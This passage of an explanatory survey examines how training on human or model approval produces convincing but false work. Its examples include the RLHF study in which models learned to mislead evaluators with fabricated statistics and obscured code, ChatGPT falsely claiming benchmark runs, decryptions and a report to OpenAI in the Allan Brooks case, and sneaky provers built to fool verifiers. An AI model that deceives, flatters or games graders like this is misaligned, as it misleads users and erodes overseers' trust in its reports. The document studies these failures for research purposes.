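The team then had people judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

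| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there does not come from a change in which questions it missed. In the first setup, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss after the model was trained. They put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs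 and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The reading model invented evidence even before this training, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. They were more convincing afterward. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected toward open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers' funds would increase, and quoted studies that put the benefit to the British and American economies in the billions. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. Even real statistics would not have supported the answer, because a benefit to a national economy is no evidence that publishers' income would rise.

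The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, an argument sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, the arguments tended to support the same wrong answer throughout, and the flaws in their causal reasoning were harder to spot.

The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent, but it was clearly laid out and evaluators could easily find the error. The team also tried to detect the trained model's wrong programs by probing its internal activity, but the probe did little better than chance. Probes of this type had detected deliberately planted faults in another model's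 code almost perfectly.

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for a right answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell, and their acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than in the main experiment. On reading questions, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and led many evaluators to answer "unsure". This fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that reasoning can deteriorate when training rewards only the answer.

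The model already invented evidence before the reward was introduced, which is consistent with imitation. But imitation alone can't explain why the inventions became much more persuasive under a reward based on human judgment than under the control, a reward based on correctness.

### Arguments about passages the model had barely seen

The reading experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll discovered it when they tried to build on the experiment's code, and they describe it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the originals, and it judged that 88.6 percent of the cut passages in the training set no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at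 all.

The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognize it. This resembles the earlier worked example, in which no valid proof was in reach. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the original code, the policy ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of questions. The policy also could not answer that the passage was too short, so the incentive to guess probably contributed to the wrong answers. The reward model then favored whatever argument made the guess sound best.

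Chandna and colleagues fixed the setup that used a reward based on general preferences. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, which required a newer Llama model that could handle longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment.

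When they again cut the policy's passages short and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance. Full passages therefore account for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so it must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they chose the restrictions to simulate people who don't have time to check a long source, and that common training software also cuts off long inputs. They also say they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. But their paper had called the setup standard without mentioning the restrictions. Chandna and colleagues also note that judges in the earlier debate study that inspired the design had a tool for verifying quotations, which would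 have exposed invented ones.

The critique does not overturn the measurements of human error, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. The evaluators could consult the full passage, yet they accepted more wrong answers from a model trained against a grader that could not see it. So arguments that score well with a grader that lacks the source can also fool a hurried reader who has it. The experiment is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training, because developers would normally try to give both the model and the grader the text they need.

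The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this truncation and a tight limit on program length explained most of the effect. But the result is less closely related to pseudo-rigor, because tangled code hides an error without appearing to support the program's correctness.

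Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for the approval of users rather than paid raters has already led deployed systems to mislead people. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users found absurdly flattering, and withdrew it within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as explaining that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* is more tentative, suggesting that several changes, including some to memory, may have combined to cause the flattery.

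### Allan Brooks and "chronoarithmics"

On May 6, 2025, about a week after OpenAI withdrew that update, the corporate recruiter Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks, the chatbot persuaded him that he had founded a new kind of mathematics. The most detailed account is a New York Times investigation from August 2025, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks gave the reporters his full transcript, which runs to more than 3,000 pages and includes over a million words from ChatGPT. They read hundreds of the pages and used AI systems to search and summarize the text.

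Brooks, who had not finished high school, remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful" and helped him develop it into "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. Most of the apparent support for the theory came from calculations that ChatGPT reported doing.

Milton (2026) recounts the events in order in *Man vs. Machine*. ChatGPT first applied the theory to the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. It guided Brooks through running Python code he could not understand and told him they had tested their discoveries against real benchmarks. Then it claimed to have broken modern encryption. Brooks wrote to cryptographers that his system had "successfully breached standardized post-quantum cryptographic algorithms", and he alerted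 the US National Security Agency and other agencies. Later, ChatGPT claimed to have used the theory to decode a radio signal from deep space.

According to the Times investigation, ChatGPT began by writing genuine programs to attack encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas and programs for the newspaper and was not persuaded. He said they blurred precise technical terms with informal meanings of the same words. He also thought that the long, polished replies, often set out as numbered lists, helped make the work look rigorous. Brooks and the friends he showed it to could not see through this.

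Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check on the work more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. When he asked on May 13 whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". If each check had had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the error, the chance of all 50 missing it would have been about 1 in 200. But the checks were not independent, because they came from the same model and most of them followed a long conversation that treated the theory as a breakthrough.

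Someone who can't follow the mathematics can still easily test a claim to have broken encryption by encrypting a message and asking the claimant to read it. Milton reports that one cryptography expert sent Brooks puzzles to crack and then stopped responding. In the Times account, Brooks received only one reply, from a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, which made the lack of support look like further evidence for them.

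Brooks also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, twice. The first time, it replied that if his theory were viable, it would show a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". This conditional answer did not weaken his belief. By May 24, he had realized that his earlier questions were leading, so he described the situation neutrally as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then asked whether ChatGPT had really run the benchmarks and decryptions, and Gemini said it had not. For half an hour he copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the work was fake.

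The Times reporters attribute Gemini's verdict to the fact that it had not helped build the story. But a fresh opinion was not enough the first time, so the neutral wording probably mattered too.

Along with its admission, ChatGPT produced rigorous-looking documents with titles such as "reality versus simulation matrix", and it claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, investigated this claim. Adler knew of no such function, but he found the detailed messages so convincing that, despite his years of relevant experience, he began to doubt his own knowledge and asked OpenAI whether one now existed. The company confirmed that it did not.

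Although the transcript is unusually complete, the effect of apparent rigor can't be separated from that of flattery. Adler ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on one exchange of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, they flagged 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement and 91 percent for praising Brooks's uniqueness. The same flattery might have convinced him without code or equations. Brooks's state of mind may also have contributed. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

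The case also doesn't show what kind of training was responsible. The Times reporters gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both continued it in much the same way as ChatGPT. This makes it less likely that the cause was a quirk of one company's model, but it is consistent with both imitation of the earlier conversation and training on human approval, which all these companies may have used. Newer models may behave differently. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user down.

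A single case also doesn't show how common such episodes are. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations, but reported cases are an unknown fraction of the total. Some closely resemble Brooks's. Milton describes Joe Alary, whose chatbot persuaded him that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. He spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment and worked on the project for five months. When he sent his files to programmers he had hired, they found only meaningless blocks of pseudo-code.

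## Machine graders, and training provers and verifiers against each other

Training a model to write proofs takes far more grades than human experts could supply, so developers use language models as graders. Some also keep retraining the grader on the latest proofs from the model it grades, hoping it will learn to reject the kinds of flawed proofs it used to accept.

### Errors planted in olympiad solutions

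In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders by editing errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose each error to reduce the score by a certain number of points under a marking scheme. About a third of the errors were logical gaps, and almost a quarter were misapplied theorems. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

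The team measured agreement between graders with a quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49

Here O_ij is how often one grader gives i points and the other j, and E_ij is how often that would happen by chance. Identical grades give a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squared, one seven-point disagreement counts as much as 49 one-point disagreements.

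The two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, all 20 models stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. Without those aids, as when someone grades the proof of a new theorem, no model exceeded 0.53. The table gives averages over repeated single gradings for six of the models.

| Grader | Agreement, with reference and scheme | Average grading error, with reference and scheme | Agreement without them |
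|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | −0.6 points | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | +1.5 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | +1.9 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | 0.04 |

When given the reference solution, 18 of the 20 models graded too generously on average. In Arunkumar and colleagues' training runs, such optimistic verifiers did the most damage per unit of selection error. One possible reason for the generous grades is that the flawed solutions were edited copies of the reference, so they would have looked right to a grader that checked for resemblance. Without the reference, several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded too harshly.

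Some of the weakness comes from how people use the models. When Ospanov and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro argue for each of the eight possible grades and then judge which case was fairest, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. They also built TROJAN, a system in which a language model plants errors in correct proofs and criticizes its own work until the errors match a target grade. Training a small Qwen model on these proofs cut its average overgrading from 3.2 points to 0.3, although its agreement with the experts reached only 0.35.

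The test used 48 solutions to six problems, so the gap between the best model and the experts could partly be chance. The newest models in the test date from spring 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors a model learns to make when it is rewarded for a grader's approval.

### Style and borrowed authority

A grader can reach a respectable accuracy without following any mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* shows this with a simple rule, tested on a well-known set of graded proofs. The rule marks a proof as right only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a dividing line of three dashes. It was correct 65 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 was correct 61 percent of the time. The rule worked because models often fail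 at geometry and because the strongest provers in the collection happened to separate their sections with dashes.

The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge proofs. With one prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23 to 54 percent. On a balanced set, where each problem had equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60 to 63 percent, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that the judge had mostly learned to recognize the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

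A strong grader can also make errors that repetition doesn't fix. The same team had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs that a much weaker model had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor supplying a reference solution helped. The errors were therefore largely systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit them. If one proof in 50 were valid, a grader with this error rate would accept about seven bad proofs for every good one.

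Signs of authority also influence LLM judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and gave weight to authoritative cues and formatting. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a reference may raise an answer's score even if irrelevant or invented. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a related weakness, in which a judge checks only whether the conclusion is right and overlooks fallacies such as circular reasoning. Empty phrases that announce reasoning can also influence judges, as in the training run that ended with a policy writing little except "Thought Process:".

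A judge's explanation may not reveal these influences. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers, each labeled with a supposed source and date. Both models favored answers labeled as an expert's over those labeled as human, and answers labeled as human over those labeled as machine-written. They also favored answers labeled as new. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges' written reasons rarely mention such labels.

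### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a grader becomes harder to fool if it trains on the outputs that fooled it. They ran the tests at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems.

Researchers wanted solutions that a weaker reader could check. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later its text became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these texts less accurately and more slowly than the original model's.

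The game has a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores them. The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that it accepts. The aim is a prover and verifier with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs:

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution h(x) is correct and gets the full score, v(x, h(x)) = 1.
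- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover s of the same kind, if s(x) is incorrect, it gets no score, v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a scoring rule first, the provers respond as well as they can, and no player gains by changing strategy. The proof allows a prover to be any function from problems to solutions, so it doesn't guarantee that training real networks will reach such an equilibrium. In practice, the team aimed for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that is rarely fooled by limited attacks.

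Training proceeds in rounds, each with two steps:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, in equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. An answer key determines which are correct.
2. The prover also starts afresh and trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, playing each role half the time.

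The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If the score is V′ above average, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. All other solutions get −1. Suppose four attempts score 4, 3, 1 and 0, for an average of 2, and only the first is correct. In the helpful role they earn 2, −1, −1 and −1. In the sneaky role they earn −2, 1, −1 and −1. A sneaky prover therefore gains nothing from an obviously wrong solution.

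The verifier became harder to fool. From round to round, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find wrong solutions with high scores. Both roles shared one network, which could have slowed the sneaky prover, so the team also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. Except in the initial round, none of them found an exploit within 8,000 steps against a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover (measured by training computation). Two of the three could still exploit a verifier one thousandth the prover's size until round 4.

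The wrong solutions that still got high scores had subtler flaws. Sneaky solutions from early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes and non sequiturs. One from a later round works out the cost of painting three rooms. It correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet and is right to divide by 400 square feet per gallon, but it gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps follow from that number. Anyone with a calculator can find this flaw, unlike those in the obfuscated arguments that troubled debate researchers, but a reader who skims the solution will probably miss it.

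The evidence that people found the later flaws harder to spot is weak. It comes from a pilot study with ten participants, who judged the solutions in order of round over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue could have affected the participants' accuracy. In their main human test, which was better designed, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgments of solutions in random order, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately.

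Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar results, but training became unstable with a verifier one ten-thousandth the size. In one solution from that run, the prover repeatedly announces that it will define useful concepts and notation, defines nothing, and then multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190. The text looks like a careful setup, and a verifier that weak presumably could not tell that it wasn't one.

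A verifier as large as the prover also worked badly. It didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Training for clarity reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for right answers. They propose dividing the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A solver trains only for right answers and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping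 the same answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the right answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0 percent right and the translator 56.9 percent, while a prover trained in the original game got only 22.3 percent. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had improved. But the experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024, covered only two rounds and had no human readers. The original game also produced much worse results here than at OpenAI. Kim and Lee note that their prover didn't reason before it wrote, which may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

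Separating the two tasks creates a new difficulty when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43 percent of the test problems. A prover in the original game can learn to solve a problem it got wrong, but the translator has to keep the answer it was given. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when this answer is wrong, both translators are trying to trick the verifier.

Their reward includes a term that seems meant to discourage this. When the solver's answer is wrong, a write-up that scores v′ standard deviations above average gets a reward of −v′. But a write-up that scores below average gets −2, and in a group of four no score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above average. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer therefore still gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one. Even when the answer is right, the explanation came after it and may not report how the solver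 found it.

### Invented faults and meta-verification

The games described so far need an answer key, which most proof problems don't have. *DeepSeekMath-V2* started from expert grades instead. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidate proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to critique each proof and predict its grade.

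At first, the reward did not depend on whether the critique was true. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 because one lemma lacked a justification, a verifier that predicted 0.5 and blamed a nonexistent arithmetic error still got full reward. Such an invented error is pseudo-rigor in the verifier, and it would mislead a prover that tried to fix the proof.

The remedy was to grade the critiques as well, which Shao and colleagues call meta-verification. Experts scored critiques on whether the faults existed and whether they justified the grade. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores, and its verdict became part of the first verifier's reward:

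R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

Because the terms multiply, a critique that gets 0 from the meta-verifier gets no reward, even if the predicted grade is right. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later verifier with a looser version of this rule. Another model sorts the verifier's output into four classes. A "poor match" still gets half the reward, and only a verdict in the wrong direction gets none.

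With meta-verification, the average quality of the critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted grades stayed the same. The meta-verifier's score was also part of the training reward, so a verifier that had only learned to write critiques the meta-verifier scored highly would have shown the same rise. Expert scores for critiques from before and after meta-verification was added would have been stronger evidence that the critiques improved.

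Shao and colleagues next trained a proof generator against the verifier. The generator writes a proof and then grades it, under the same rules as the verifier. Its reward is

R = R_format · (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = R_score · R_meta

where R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof and R_Z rewards an accurate and well-justified self-assessment. If the generator claims full marks for a proof that the verifier grades 0, it earns nothing. If it admits that the proof fails and explains why, it can earn 0.24.

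The incentive to be honest depends on the verifier. Suppose the verifier gives a flawed proof a grade of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the meta-verifier approves whichever self-assessment agrees with the verifier. The generator's self-assessment doesn't change the proof's grade, so honesty affects only the reward for the self-assessment. A false claim of success earns the extra 0.24 with probability p, and an honest admission earns it with probability 1 − p. Honesty therefore has the higher expected reward only if the verifier is more likely than not to catch the flaw.

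Under the grading instructions, a proof also can't get full marks if it relies on a result from a paper without proving that result. A generator therefore gains little from inventing a theorem and attributing it to a source, as long as the verifier follows this instruction.

### Expert grades for the finished system

The best evidence for this kind of training comes from human grading. Shao and colleagues ran the finished generator on three competitions, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof. The generator revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

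| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The verifier didn't assign these grades, so a generator that had only learned to get high scores from it could not have earned them. Training against a learned grader that reads the reasoning can therefore produce real proofs, whereas training against process reward models often led to collapse in earlier experiments. The system succeeded even though its generator starts from a copy of the verifier, which would have seemed risky given Kirchner and colleagues' experience with equal-sized players.

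Shao and colleagues did not train a generator without meta-verification for comparison, so their results don't show how much meta-verification contributed. The base model was already strong, and the search at test time was extensive, with 64 starting proofs and repeated revision. The model could therefore probably find valid proofs for most of these problems, which in theory allows even an imperfect verifier to guide training toward such proofs.

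### A judge that checks only fluency

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler defense for verifiers rewarded only for their final verdict. The verifier writes a long check of a proof and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". Because a random verdict is right about half the time, training often rewards nonsensical checks. The team saw repeated phrases, loops and abrupt verdicts appear, earn reward and spread. In the runs they inspected, severe collapse often followed within 5 to 10 training steps.

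They added a second model that reads each check for such signs, without assessing the mathematics, and withholds the reward if it finds any. In one stretch of training it flagged between 0.6 and 2.0 percent of outputs. In a sample, its decisions matched the researchers' own reading about 96 percent of the time on both faulty and normal text.

The way training weights long and short responses caused a separate problem. One standard method gives every response the same total weight, and under it the verifier's checks gradually became nearly empty while its reward still looked healthy. Another gives every token the same weight, and under that one the checks became endless. Yang and colleagues used a mixture of 60 percent the first method and 40 percent the second. For two responses of 100 and 900 tokens, the first method splits the weight 50 to 50, the second 10 to 90, and the mixture 34 to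 66.

Training became stable, and accuracy on 238 human-graded proofs rose from 71.6 to 76.8 percent for the smallest verifier and from 72.5 to 82.4 percent for the largest. But the smallest verifier still failed to reject about 43 percent of the flawed proofs, a figure calculated from its results on each type of error. It failed to reject 44 percent of the proofs that relied on made-up conclusions.

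The fluency judge doesn't address this weakness, because it removes checks that read badly and pseudo-rigor usually reads well. A well-written critique that names a nonexistent fault would pass, and catching it requires something like meta-verification.

### Whether the cycle converges

Moya and colleagues proved that a verifier's errors can't be detected from its rewards alone, so repeating the cycle can only help reliably if new information comes from outside. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, an answer key provides that information, and the verifier improved. The key covers only final answers, so the game trains the verifier to reject wrong answers with convincing support, but not right answers with flawed or idle steps, which are another kind of pseudo-rigor.

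Some of the improvement was also specific to the attack that the verifier had trained on. In a variant without roles, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, and accuracy generally took longer to collapse with each successive round. When the team tested these verifiers with attackers that used the other two rewards, robustness rose only in some cases, as one would expect if retraining closes the gaps that the last prover found but leaves others open.

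The verifier can also learn to recognize a prover's style while learning little about mathematics. When the reward put more weight on correctness, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which even a tiny classifier could tell apart. A verifier can then score well by recognizing the sneaky style, and in this variant it did not steadily become harder to fool. *V1* (2026) warns of a simpler failure when a generator and verifier train together. If the verifier is rewarded for recognizing wrong solutions, the generator may drift into writing empty ones, because those are the easiest to judge.

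Surface style still strongly affects verifiers trained on varied proofs. Yang and colleagues rewrote the proofs in their test set in the style of forum posts, textbooks and research articles. The smallest verifier's accuracy fell from 76.8 percent on the original proofs to 58.2 percent on the forum versions and about 68 percent on the other two. Rewriting may have changed more than the style, but training a policy against this verifier could push the policy toward the styles that the verifier judges least accurately.

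DeepSeek's cycle also depended on outside information, and it received less as training went on. In the last two iterations, the system labeled its own training proofs without human graders. It wrote many critiques of each proof, used meta-verification to check any faults they reported, and labeled the proof correct if it confirmed none. Repetition works well against random oversights. If each critique has a 10 percent chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 independent critiques all miss it is about 1 in 850. But if the verifier can't recognize a certain kind of flaw, every critique misses it, and the proof enters the training data labeled correct. GPT-5's seven false acceptances, which majority voting didn't remove, suggest that such blind spots exist.

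Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figures. The most direct test of convergence would be to have experts grade a sample of accepted proofs after every iteration and see whether the share of bad ones keeps falling. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Kirchner's group report such a test.

The competition results suggest that any remaining blind spots did little harm on problems of that difficulty. The proofs that experts accepted in full had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. Shao and colleagues report that the generator typically identified the real faults in its own proofs on the four problems it did not fully solve.

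## Field evidence: invented references

Training experiments can show what a model learns from a verifier, but not how much pseudo-rigor ends up in documents that people rely on. Invented references are the easiest form to count because checking whether a cited paper exists doesn't require following the argument, and a program can often do it.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases and accepted near matches. A language model then removed references to news stories and other non-academic documents, and corrected badly extracted titles. About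 1.5 percent of references remained unmatched, and the team looked these up in Google Scholar.

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented. It may have a garbled title or come from a journal that no database covers, and such references existed long before ChatGPT. The team therefore didn't try to classify individual references. They treated the unmatched rate in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it. If u₀ is the earlier rate and ε the excess, the probability that an unmatched reference is invented is

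p = ε / (ε + u₀)

For example, if the earlier rate was 0.2 percent and the excess is 0.4 percent, two thirds of the unmatched references would be inventions. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a check on this method in which students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The predicted share of inventions fell within the margin of error for all four, but with samples of 100 that margin is roughly ten percentage points either way.

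| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, which looks more exact than it is. The data end in August, and a fitted exponential curve supplies the remaining months. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked a 10 percent sample and must have scaled up the result. Rounding the estimate to "about 150,000" would be fairer.

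Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound, partly because they count only titles that don't exist, so a real title with the wrong authors passes their test. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a study of peer-reviewed conference proceedings, also counts substantial mismatches in the list of authors.

Invented references tend to make up a small part of a paper's reference list, where they are easy to overlook. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Moderators at arXiv reject some of the affected papers, usually for other reasons, but an estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references get past moderation. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the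 published version.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that identifies one record. If the record didn't match the cited title, the system searched four databases for the title. It classed the reference as fabricated if none contained it, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed under another identifier. The system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

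Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports a rise from about 4 fake citations per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. This rate counts every fake citation, so a paper with 18 of them counts 18 times. The share of papers with at least one fake citation rose from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277, or from about 3.5 to 36 per 10,000.

The two audits found very different rates of invented references. In late 2025 the Lancet rate was 51.3 per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013 percent of references, roughly a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central that August. The Lancet audit checked only references with PubMed identifiers, which probably explains much of the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's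 identifier. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' matching software attached many of these identifiers by mistake. The Lancet audit is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total number of invented references.

The AI system's known error rate is too small to explain the trend. Its precision was 91 percent, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may have been false alarms. The team did not estimate how many fake references the system missed. The team had validated the system on 500 records, but Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about how the system worked.

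Other explanations for the rise are harder to rule out. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues also mention changes in which journals the archive indexes and more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, two researchers were the core coauthors of 11 papers containing 15 fabricated references.

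The timing suggests, but does not prove, that language models caused the rise in invented references. Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, but preprints appear almost at once and show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise began when AI search and research assistants started generating citations automatically. They also found more invented references in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). This is evidence that language models are a major cause, though it shows little about how authors used them.

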